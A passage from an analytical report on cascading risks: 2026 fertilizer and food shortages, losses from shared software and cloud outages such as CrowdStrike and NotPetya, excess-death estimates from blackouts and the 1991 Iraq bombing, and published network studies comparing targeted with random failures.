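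By September the shortage had eased for some products. Urea and ammonia prices were returning to their earlier levels, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026). Phosphate was still scarce and expensive because producers could not get enough sulfur.

The 2026 harvest has been good so far. On December 4, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast world cereal production of 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7% less than in 2025. Its late May forecast was slightly lower, at 2,982 million tonnes (MercoPress, *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline*, 2026). The December figure is still a forecast, but most of the northern harvest is already in, so it is much closer to the final result than the warnings issued in the spring. That production amounts to about a kilogram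 of grain per person per day, although a large part of it goes to animals and biofuel.

Food prices in November were 5.4% higher than a year earlier, a moderate rise given the size of the disruption. The FAO (2026) expects cereal stocks to grow by 1.8%, but much of that growth is wheat that Russia and Ukraine cannot easily export, so it does little for hungry households in Somalia.

The 2026 harvest is also an incomplete test, because many farmers in the north had probably bought their fertilizer before the war, and fertilizer was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June. The FAO says that high fertilizer and fuel costs are now affecting planting decisions for 2027. In South Africa, the area planted with maize could shrink by about 10%, partly because of the drought risk from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The war would therefore not be the only cause of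 a worse harvest in 2027.

### Who bears the losses

Hunger can rise sharply even when harvests change little. In *Projected increase in acute food insecurity due to the Middle East conflict* (2026), the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) projected that 45 million more people could fall into acute hunger in 2026, which would raise the total in 53 countries from 318 million to 363 million. The WFP modeled how energy prices feed into local food prices, and assumed that the conflict would continue to the end of June with oil at about $100 a barrel.

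Both assumptions roughly came true, but the 45 million is a projection. Three months later, the WFP estimated that the crisis was putting basic food out of reach for about 6 million more people: 2.5 million in Somalia, 2.3 million in Afghanistan and 1.3 million in Sri Lanka. These figures were also partly forecasts. The Afghan figure depended on a long closure of the border with Pakistan and further escalation in the Middle East, so the war in the Gulf cannot account for all of it.

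The projection is consistent with the harvest figures because in many of these places the markets have food that families cannot afford. Somalia imports all its oil and 90% of its cereals, so it pays more for grain, for shipping it, and for trucking it inland. A household that spends most of its income on food has little else to cut when prices rise. In a rich country, the same increase in world prices takes up a much smaller share of a household's budget, and the government may pay some of it.

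For the crisis to kill 10 million people, more than one in five of the additional 45 million facing acute hunger would have to die. The 2026 figures give no indication of a toll that large, though many children who survive severe hunger may suffer lasting harm.

Cooking fuel has the same problem. About 3.4 billion people in developing countries cook mainly with LPG, and the loss of exports from the Gulf left some poor households unsure whether they could cook a meal, according to the IEA newsletter that KeyFacts Energy republished. Sri Lanka lost out in another way, because it gets 44% of its remittances (money sent home by workers abroad) from the Gulf and sells 45% of its tea exports there. When business in the Gulf suffers, Sri Lankan families can lose income just as their food and fuel become more expensive.

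Trade protects countries that can pay for substitutes. When they do, the price rises for everyone else, and those who can't afford it go without. Aid could cover some of the shortfall, but the World Food Programme buys food and fuel at the same higher prices while its funding shrinks. It now expects to feed 1.5 million fewer people in 2026 than it had planned.

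## Counting failures of shared software and cloud services

A shortage of oil or fertilizer takes weeks to reach another continent, but a faulty software update can do so in minutes because companies in dozens of countries download updates to the same product from the same supplier. The faulty update can cross borders that would stop a blackout, but it reaches only the supplier's customers, so an office that uses a competitor's product may keep working while its neighbors cannot.

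The first stage is a common-cause failure. A cascade may follow when the businesses that own the computers can't operate. An airline that can't assign crews strands its passengers, and a carmaker that can't run its plants stops ordering parts.

### The CrowdStrike update

Large organizations use CrowdStrike's software to detect intruders on their computers. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update with a programming error, and Windows machines that installed it crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024).

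Many of those machines did important work. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against outages, studied the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The update disrupted all the airlines among them and about three quarters of the health and banking companies, but only 5% of the manufacturers, according to Cyber Daily. Parametrix (2024) estimated the direct loss to these companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

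*Who Governs the Machine?* cites worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion, which may be too low. The modeling company Kovrr put the cost to the UK alone at up to £2.3 billion (about $3 billion), according to Reinsurance News. Adding that upper estimate to the Fortune 500 figure gives over $8 billion before counting smaller US companies or any other country. Insurers expected to pay only a small part of the total. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. CyberCube thought this could be the largest insured cyber loss in 20 years, but still far below the extreme scenarios that insurers model, according to CIR Magazine.

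Repair was slow because someone had to work on each computer in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports failures at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals checked with internet scans. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing records and medical images. Of the outages the researchers could time by scanning network addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected software was back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

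Some businesses took much longer to recover than their computers did. Delta canceled around 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with all the changes. American Airlines, by comparison, canceled about 400 flights on the first day and 50 on the second.

Nobody has measured the amplification factor, so this is a rough guess. If each machine took an hour to fix, at $100 an hour, the direct damage was $850 million. A total loss of $10 billion would make the factor about 12.

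### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage, so a fault at one provider can stop thousands of businesses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, divides its service into regions that are supposed to fail separately, much as synchronous areas do. On October 19 and 20, 2025, its Northern Virginia region had problems for about 14.5 hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the automated system that maintains internet addresses for a widely used database service. One copy of a program in that system was running late and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left the service with no addresses, so neither customers nor AWS's own systems could open new connections to it.

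Engineers fixed this in under three hours, but a cascade had already started inside AWS. The software that manages AWS's servers relies on the same database and had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this. A backlog of network settings then caused automatic health checks to take working equipment out of service. The knock-on problems lasted about four times as long as the original fault.

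Servers that were already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Most of the damage was limited to the Virginia region, although a few functions that depended on it failed worldwide. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected more than 70,000 organizations, according to Actuarial Review. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) puts US companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million.

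Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to websites and apps. On November 18, an oversized file crashed traffic-handling software across Cloudflare's network, which serves a large share of the world's websites. Each outage lasted hours, and dividing the networks into regions did little to contain the fault because both companies send the same settings to equipment around the world.

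Insurers worry about such failures because they usually assume that customers' losses are independent, and *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains that a massive cloud failure breaks this assumption. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an outage this year. If the outages are independent, the insurer will receive about 100 claims and almost certainly no more than 150. If the companies all fail together because they share one provider, it has a 99% chance of receiving no claims and a 1% chance of receiving 10,000.

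In November 2026, a series of US outages made people suspect a shared cause. Disruptions hit every weekday from November 12 to 17, according to Chiacu, Alper and Stone in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). They included a Microsoft email outage, a nationwide halt to air travel and a network failure at the National Security Agency. Banks also had trouble with transactions, as Skinner recounts in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026).

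On November 18, intelligence director Jay Clayton told Congress that the cluster of outages was not "an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor", and the FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Officials had found no common cause. They blamed aging equipment, maintenance and more frequent patching, some of it to close flaws that AI has found. If companies everywhere are patching more often, unrelated systems can fail in the same week without sharing a defect. News coverage probably made the cluster look larger, since reporters pay more attention to small outages after a big one. But investigators had had only a few days, so their conclusion could change.

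### Losses passed on to customers and suppliers

The best measurements of the second stage, in which losses spread from one business to another, come from attacks. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that made computers' data unreadable, through tax software that most companies in Ukraine used. NotPetya was not a bounded attack, because it spread by itself, but the losses that spread to other companies show what happens when large suppliers suddenly stop operating.

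*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. These companies lost $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drugmaker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The paper compares each of 233 customers of these companies with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country, from 2014 to 2018. If profits in the two groups moved together before the attack and diverged afterwards, the attack is the likely reason.

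Relative to the comparison group, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the profit of a typical company in the sample. Crosignani and colleagues convert this into a loss of $7.3 billion, four times what the victims lost. Adding the victims' own losses gives a total of $9.1 billion and an amplification factor of about 5.

The $7.3 billion loss estimate is much less certain than the fall in profits. The comparison counts every customer equally, and the customers' combined assets were roughly $9 trillion. Applying the average fall to all of those assets would give a loss of more than $100 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on the losses assumed for the largest customers. The researchers call their figure conservative.

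The study found losses among the victims' direct customers, but no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers of those customers. Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9% of assets, while those with at least five had no measurable loss. Affected customers used their cash and borrowed from banks, and did not cut jobs or investment. Gofman (2020), discussing the study at a conference, noted that losses could also spread through trade credit or through computer links between companies. Some customers might have been infected by the malware themselves, which would make their losses part of the first stage, but this would not easily explain why having more suppliers helped so much.

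In the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, losses spread mainly to suppliers. JLR shut down its computer systems after an intrusion in late August 2025 and stopped production for five weeks. Output fell by nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*, and JLR had about 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations (Wells, 2025).

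The direction probably differed because of who could easily find a replacement. Maersk's customers needed another shipping line at short notice, while its suppliers could wait or sell to someone else. A supplier that makes seats for one JLR model has no other buyer for them. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, and DW describes the guarantee as more for the suppliers' benefit than the carmaker's. City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack* reports that more than half of the total cost fell on JLR itself, so the amplification factor was below 2.

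### Why the losses stayed small

| Event | Duration | Estimated loss | Amplification factor | Share of annual world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Three to four weeks at many victims | $9.1 billion for the companies studied | About 5 | 0.01% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to ten days | Up to $10 billion | Perhaps 12 | 0.01% |
| JLR, 2025 | Five-week halt, full recovery expected after four months | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), UK only | Below 2 | 0.002% |
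| AWS, 2025 | 14.5 hours | $0.5 to $0.65 billion, US companies only | Unknown | Under 0.001% |

The JLR attack caused the longest stoppage but has the lowest factor, partly because the carmaker's own losses kept growing. The factors are rough and measure different things, but all are below the factor of about 20 for the 2007–09 financial crisis. Reaching $10 trillion would take a thousand events the size of the CrowdStrike outage.

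World output is about $315 billion a day, so losing $10 trillion would take 32 days if all work stopped and more than ten months if a tenth of it stopped. The CrowdStrike update reached under 1% of Windows machines and left most of them down for hours or days. It left their data intact, so a technician could repair a machine just by deleting one file.

People also worked around the failures. Maersk handled 80% of its normal volume, much of it manually, during the ten days it took to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Some sales were delayed rather than lost. The skin-care company Beiersdorf, another NotPetya victim, said that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next.

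Destroyed data would make recovery much slower. The malware wiped every copy of the directory that controls access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect before the attack, the journalist Andy Greenberg later reported. Hospitals that switch to emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, compared with a median disruption of about five hours to hospital groups' record systems in Tully and colleagues' study. When ransomware hit Ireland's health service in 2021, backup systems held only basic patient data from the previous 7 to 15 days, which soon became useless (*A resilient workforce*). Staff kept basic care going by hand but could not do routine diagnostic work normally.

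Maersk's losses give a rough estimate of what destroyed data could cost. Maersk lost $300 million and rebuilt 49,000 machines, or about $6,100 per machine. At that rate, wiping the 8.5 million machines in the CrowdStrike outage would have cost $52 billion, about 0.05% of world output. Wiping a hundred times as many, which is most of the Windows machines in the world, would cost about $5 trillion. The rate is probably too high for the many home computers in that total, but too low for businesses, because Maersk could buy new machines and hire help while most of the world was unaffected.

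Damaged hardware would be worse still, because crews can't fix a burned-out motor or a ruined controller by reinstalling software. The Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that its JLR estimate could rise if the attack had significantly affected operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. If an attack broke the same specialized part at hundreds of plants, their owners would all have to wait for replacements from the few factories that make it, as utilities do for large transformers.

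## Converting lost services into deaths

To estimate deaths from an outage, an assessor has to know what people die of when services stop and whether the death rate rises as the outage continues, because financial losses and hours of lost service do not convert into deaths at a fixed rate.

### How an outage kills

Some of the first deaths in a blackout come from what people use to replace grid power. Generators and charcoal grills used indoors can poison people with carbon monoxide, which has no smell, and candles can start fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, attribute four of the eight officially reported deaths in that blackout to causes of this kind.

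Other people need electricity for their treatment. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and almost 17% do in some neighborhoods. In the 2003 blackout, elevators stopped, as did the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Someone with heart disease might then have to carry water up ten flights of stairs while ambulances are slow and the pharmacy is closed.

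Weather can matter more than any of this. A house without heating or air conditioning is dangerous mainly when it is very cold outside, as in Texas in February 2021, or very hot.

The causes of death change as an outage gets longer. People with kidney failure miss dialysis, and people with diabetes run out of insulin. When water treatment and sewage pumping stop, diarrhea spreads and kills mostly small children. Deaths from hunger usually come last, because most adults can survive for weeks with very little food.

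### Counting deaths that nobody attributes to the outage

To estimate excess deaths, researchers use past records to predict how many people would have died without the event, then subtract this from the number who died. For the three days starting with the 2025 blackout, Spain's mortality monitoring system predicted 3,483 deaths and recorded 3,630, an excess of 147. Because the excess is small relative to total deaths, a 1% error in the prediction would change it by 35, or about a quarter.

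The estimate of excess deaths therefore depends heavily on the prediction. Barbiellini Amidei, Fedeli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Overall and Cause-Specific Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared four prediction methods on the same Italian deaths, from a simple average of the two previous years to models that project trends and seasonal patterns. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* instead averages 16 models.

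The period over which deaths are counted also affects the estimate. If a blackout kills very frail people who would have died within days anyway, deaths rise at first and then fall below normal, which epidemiologists call mortality displacement, or harvesting. A three-day count then shows an excess that a one-week count may not.

### Blackouts of a day or two

Anderson and Bell (2012) studied the August 2003 blackout in New York City, using daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 and adjusting for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%). There were about 90 excess deaths in total, a 28% increase according to the review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Accidents normally cause a small share of deaths, so most of the extra deaths were from disease, and a count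 of accidents would have missed them. Mortality stayed slightly above normal for the rest of the month, so the rise is not explained by people dying a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

The evidence from Spain's 2025 blackout is weaker. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports the monitoring system's estimate of 147 excess deaths, 4.2% above the expected number, with a range of −35 to 330. The paper compares this with 162 days without a national blackout, from the same season of 2025 and five earlier years. Of those days, 11 (about 7%) began a three-day period with a larger excess.

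Konstantinoudis and Riou used a different model, trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024, and estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days (28 to 300). They report this as a 2.4% increase, but 167 is nearly 5% of the deaths the monitoring system expected. Their estimate for the whole week falls to 72 and could easily be zero. Displacement would produce such a drop. They found no clear excess in Portugal, although it lost power for about as long.

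The two Spanish estimates are fairly close, but they describe the same deaths, so the second adds less confirmation than it seems to. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, whereas Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over. The blackout probably killed well over a hundred people in Spain.

Even if it did, that is between 3 and 4 deaths per million people, compared with about 11 per million in New York. Spain's outage was shorter and came in mild spring weather, while New York's began on an afternoon above 90°F (32°C). Konstantinoudis and Riou also cite increases of 2% to 6% after smaller New York outages and 11% after a 2019 typhoon blackout in Tokyo. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, which also studied the Tokyo area, found little effect on mortality. New York's 28% is therefore at the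 high end for a short outage, and using it for other places will probably overstate the early deaths.

### Months without power in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico officially recorded 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* explains that the island had not adopted the US protocol for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. People often treat two well-known later estimates, 2,975 and 4,645, as competing figures.

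The figure of 2,975 comes from a George Washington University study for the Puerto Rican government, whose summary Latino Rebels published. The researchers used death records from September 2017 to February 2018, and their range was 2,658 to 3,290. They also had to adjust for migration, because the population fell by about 8% in five months, from 3.33 million to 3.05 million, and fewer residents means fewer expected deaths. About 2,400 people normally die on the island each month, so ignoring an 8% fall would miss nearly 200 excess deaths a month. Weather Underground describes the researchers' two scenarios, a "census scenario" without this migration and a "displacement scenario" with it. The figure of 2,975 is from the displacement scenario.

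The other estimate comes from a household survey. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues) compared the death rate among surveyed households with the island's official rate for the same months of 2016. The surveyed rate was 62% higher, which implied 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. The interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen homes (Harvard FXB Center, 2018) and heard of 38 deaths after the hurricane (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hurricane Maria death toll in Puerto Rico could exceed 4,000*).

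At the 2016 rate, the same households would have had about 23 deaths. The estimate therefore rests on 15 extra deaths, each representing about 300 on the island. A count of 38 can easily be a dozen too high or too low by chance, which alone roughly accounts for the published range of 793 to 8,498. That range includes 2,975, so the two studies are consistent, but the one based on death records is much more precise. The survey may also have missed deaths, since nobody could report the death of a person who had lived alone.

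The survey also recorded what families thought had happened, which death records cannot show. They attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

Both totals include deaths from wind, floods and blocked roads, so they overstate the effect of losing power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home* isolates that effect better, because it compares homes that lost power in Hurricane Irma with homes that went through the same storm and kept it. After seven days, deaths were about 25% higher in the homes that lost power, and after 30 days they were about 10% higher.

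The 2,975 excess deaths in Puerto Rico put mortality about 22% above normal for the period. That was a smaller percentage rise than New York had in two days, although Puerto Rico's outage lasted for months. Death rates evidently do not have to keep climbing during a long outage. But the US mainland was still functioning, so it could send Puerto Rico fuel, food and water and take in people who left.

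### Iraq after the 1991 bombing

Iraq is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when an attack disables a whole country's infrastructure. In early 1991, six weeks of bombing cut off nearly all its electricity and, as a result, much of its clean water. UN sanctions were already restricting Iraq's trade, and it had imported about 70% of its food. Uprisings broke out in the north and south as soon as the war ended.

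In the summer of 1991, an international team visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households in Iraq and asked women about all their children born since 1985. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992). Of 16,076 children, 768 had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 3.2 times as high after the war began as before, which implied more than 46,900 extra child deaths in eight months. The death rate rose about fourfold for babies over a month old but less than twofold for newborns, which fits dirty water and poor food better than problems at birth.

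Daponte (1993), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, extended the survey's results to all ages. The team had found 93 infant deaths per 1,000 births after the war, and Daponte estimated that the rate would otherwise have been 37. She then estimated deaths at other ages from standard life tables, which relate them to infant mortality. She concluded that the health effects of the war caused 111,000 excess deaths in 1991. About 110,000 people would normally have died that year, so the death rate doubled, and the excess deaths amounted to 0.6% of the population of 18.4 million. By Daponte's count, the fighting directly killed about 3,500 civilians, so the indirect civilian toll was about 30 times larger. The US Census Bureau assumed a smaller rise in infant deaths and estimated 70,000 excess deaths.

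Both totals may be far too high. Three large surveys carried out in Iraq since 2003 all show only a slight rise in child mortality between 1990 and 1991 (Dyson and Cetorelli 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the 1991 survey probably understated child deaths before the war and overstated them afterwards. They also conclude that Saddam Hussein's government, hoping to get the sanctions lifted, rigged the 1999 Unicef survey that had seemed to confirm a huge rise.

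The later surveys have their own weakness, because they asked women to recall deaths from at least 13 years earlier, and older women tend to leave some out. Estimates for the following years are just as far apart. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 child deaths from the war and sanctions between 1991 and 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 up to 1996. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* (Li, Flaxman and colleagues, 2016) used adults' reports about their brothers and sisters to estimate about 40,000 adult deaths from the Gulf War. Those deaths were mainly from injuries, so they are barely relevant to the dispute over child deaths.

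Regional differences also suggest that fighting and flight explain a good part of the national increase in child mortality. In Ascherio's data, child mortality rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, where the government was crushing uprisings and many people had fled. It rose 1.7-fold in Baghdad, which also lost its electricity. Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, concedes that it can be impossible to separate the effects of war from those of sanctions. A doubled death rate is best treated as a high estimate of the effect of losing infrastructure in Iraq.

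### From death rates to death tolls

Suppose a blackout affects 100 million people in a country where 9 in every 1,000 die each year, roughly the rate in Spain. Normally, 900,000 of them would die each year, or about 17,300 a week. If deaths rise by 28%, as in New York, a week without power causes about 4,800 excess deaths.

The table shows the same calculation for the other cases, assuming that the increase stays constant and that the normal rate is 9 per 1,000 everywhere.

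| Case | Rise in deaths | Excess deaths per week among 100 million people | Time to kill 1% of those affected | Time to kill 10 million in a worldwide blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 4.2% | 700 | 26 years | 3 years |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 22% | 3,800 | 5 years | 7 months |
| New York, 2003 | 28% | 4,800 | 4 years | 6 months |
| Iraq, 1991 (Daponte) | 100% | 17,300 | 13 months | 7 weeks |

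The world's actual death rate is nearer 7.6 per 1,000, because its population is younger than Spain's. With that correction, a worldwide blackout at New York's rate would take between four and five years to kill 1% of humanity. It would kill 10 million people in about seven months, while a blackout confined to India's grid would take around three years to kill that many. No large modern grid has been down for nearly that long.

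A faster catastrophe would require death rates well above any in the table. Killing 10% of a population within a year means raising its death rate about twelvefold. Loss of medical treatment would account for some of that increase. About half a million Americans are on dialysis, and most patients who stop die within a few weeks. Roughly 2 million have type 1 diabetes and would die without insulin. Together, these groups make up about 0.7% of the population, slightly more than the share of Iraqis who died in Daponte's estimate. But a government could keep many of them alive by giving clinics and insulin supplies priority for generators and fuel. Killing 10% of the population would require mass thirst, epidemics or famine.

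### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most extreme claim about a long blackout is that one lasting a year could kill up to 90% of Americans. William Graham and Peter Pry made this claim in written testimony in 2017. Graham chaired a commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), and Pry was on its staff. An EMP is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above a country produces one over a very wide area.

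The 90% figure goes back to a House Armed Services Committee hearing on July 10, 2008, whose transcript was published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett had read an advance copy of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack shuts down the whole country. After a year, 90% of the population is dead and only 25,000 people are still alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied that the commission thought it was "in the correct range".

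Graham argued from history and cited no study or model. He said that there was no experience of 300 million people losing their infrastructure, and that 10 percent of the population, or 30 million people, was probably about the number who could survive in a basically rural economy.

This argument is weak. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860, but nobody has shown that the land couldn't have fed more. By 1900 it had 76 million people and exported grain, with hardly any tractors, synthetic fertilizer or electricity on its farms. But the comparison with the past is too optimistic in one respect, because farmers in 1900 had millions of horses and mules and knew how to work with them, and few farmers today could switch to animals within a season.

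The United States would start with food in storage, so the number of people a rural economy can feed does not determine how many die in the first year. An adult can live on about 0.6 kg of grain a day, so 340 million people need about 75 million tonnes a year. The US maize harvest alone is usually close to 400 million tonnes, most of which goes to animals, fuel and export. Even in late summer, just before the harvest, the maize left in storage is normally enough to feed everyone for about half a year.

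The difficulty is getting food to people. Bartlett put the average city's food supply at three days, and Graham agreed. A survival ration for the whole country is about 200,000 tonnes a day, which would fill 20 trains of 100 cars each. That is well within what US railroads normally carry, and the locomotives run on diesel. Someone would still have to find the fuel, run the railroads without their usual control systems, distribute the grain in cities, and provide clean water to cook it in. Where these efforts failed, people would starve within a few months.

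For 90% to die, nearly all of this has to fail at once for months, with no useful repairs and no help from abroad. Bartlett's scenario assumed such a failure, with one weapon disabling the grid's controls, destroying the large transformers and stopping most cars. Graham said that the commission's tests supported this description, but its 2008 report on infrastructure describes tests in which most of the cars kept running. The 90% figure is a guess about a maximally effective nuclear attack, and it is no basis for estimating deaths from a bounded attack. A year-long national blackout could still kill millions of Americans.

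### Farming without industry

A global famine would require food production to fall almost everywhere. Electricity supplied only about 20% of the energy for US crop production in 2012, according to *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021), and irrigated land depends on it most. But farms also need diesel, fertilizer and pesticides, and the refineries and factories that make these need electricity.

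*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields would fall if industry stopped worldwide. It fits a statistical model of how yields vary with fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then removes those inputs. In the first year, farmers ration their stocks, and yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, yields are 35% to 48% below normal. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia lose up to 75%, while most African countries lose much less because their farmers already use few industrial inputs.

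The world's cereal harvest is about a kilogram per person per day. By a rough calculation, a fall of 35% to 48% would leave 520 to 650 grams, or about 1,800 to 2,300 calories. People need about 2,100 on average. Grain could therefore feed nearly everyone, but only if almost none of it went to animals or fuel and people shared it evenly across the world. Other foods would add to the total, and spoilage would reduce it.

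The model infers the effect of losing all inputs by comparing regions that use more with regions that use less, but no modern region has suddenly lost them all. The model may be too pessimistic, because farmers would adapt by planting more land, spreading manure, and growing more beans, which need no nitrogen fertilizer. But it may be too optimistic if farmers without tractor fuel are unable to plant or harvest some fields at all.

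In a 2021 paper on the loss of electricity and industry, yield study co-author David Denkenberger and his colleagues argued that technical solutions could save nearly everyone. One was a switch to animals for farm work and transport. Related proposals include wind-powered cargo ships, and shortwave radio for government instructions to the public. Together they show that feeding people is probably physically possible. But breeding enough draft animals would take years, and it is much less clear that governments could organize so large a change in a few months while their own communications and transport were failing.

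A loss of agriculture is easier to solve than a loss of industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a world that can grow no crops but still has its industry, where large food reserves give the United States time to scale up alternative foods. If industry fails instead, the reserves still provide time, but the country cannot build or run factories to make those foods, so farmers have to grow nearly everything by older methods.

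An average of 2,000 calories per person also doesn't show how evenly food is distributed. The Hormuz disruption made food unaffordable for millions even without a poor world harvest. After a worldwide loss of industry, yields would fall especially steeply in some of the regions that export the most grain, and few ships would have fuel to carry the remaining grain. If one person in 820 starved as a result, 10 million people would die.

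## Measuring what deliberate targeting adds

Most of the blackouts and shortages described so far began with accidents, storms or wars, and accidents and storms hit whatever is in the way. An attacker can choose the parts whose loss does the most harm, hit several of them together, and wait for a day when the system is already under strain. Past accidents are a decent guide to what an attack could do if an attack does about 3 times as much damage as a random fault of the same size, but they are nearly useless if it does 1,000 times as much.

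### Networks with hubs

The best-known argument for a high ratio comes from *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Every node in the first network had roughly the same number of links, while in the second most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

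In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference to this distance, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the evenly linked network, it hardly mattered which nodes were removed first. The internet of the time behaved like the network with hubs. It withstood the random loss of 2.5% of its nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the distance, and removing about 3% in the same way broke the network into pieces.

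Random failures seldom hit a network's hubs. Suppose 20 hubs hold together a network of 10,000 nodes. An accident that removes ten nodes has only about a 2% chance of hitting even one hub, while an attacker with a map of the network can remove ten hubs. Such a network could survive decades of accidents and still fall apart under its first deliberate attack.

### Why a map of the grid can mislead

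Power divides among all available paths, so when a substation fails, its load may move to lines that don't touch it, and a direct neighbor may end up carrying less than before. Researchers who worked only from maps of links had disagreed about whether losing busy nodes or quiet ones was most dangerous to a power grid.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared random and targeted failures using a model that calculates power flows and disconnects overloaded lines. They applied it to a standard test grid and 40 areas of the US Eastern Interconnection, removing up to ten nodes from each. Losing ten random nodes blacked out 20% of the load on average. Losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72%, and losing the ten that carried the least blacked out only 5%. Damage to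 the grid's connections was a poor guide to the size of any one blackout, and many failures that cut few connections caused very large blackouts.

The objection to maps is therefore correct, but choosing targets still helps, with a ratio of 3.6 in this model. Ten nodes were more than 1% of an average area in the study, but the Eastern Interconnection as a whole had nearly 50,000 nodes, so the result does not show that losing ten could black out 72% of the eastern United States. The model also simplifies the physics and leaves out the voltage problems that brought down the Spanish grid in 2025.

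The ratio is also lower if we compare attacks with the worst accidents instead of average ones. Suppose a fault causes a very large blackout only if it hits one of the worst 0.1% of places on one of the worst 1% of days. With 10,000 faults a year, that will happen by accident about once a decade. An attacker who knew the place and the day could cause the same blackout on the first attempt, but it would be no larger than the accidental one, so targeting a single part mainly makes a bad blackout more likely. To cause a much larger blackout than past accidents have, an attacker would have to remove several important parts together, which accidents rarely do.

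### The ball-bearing raids of 1943

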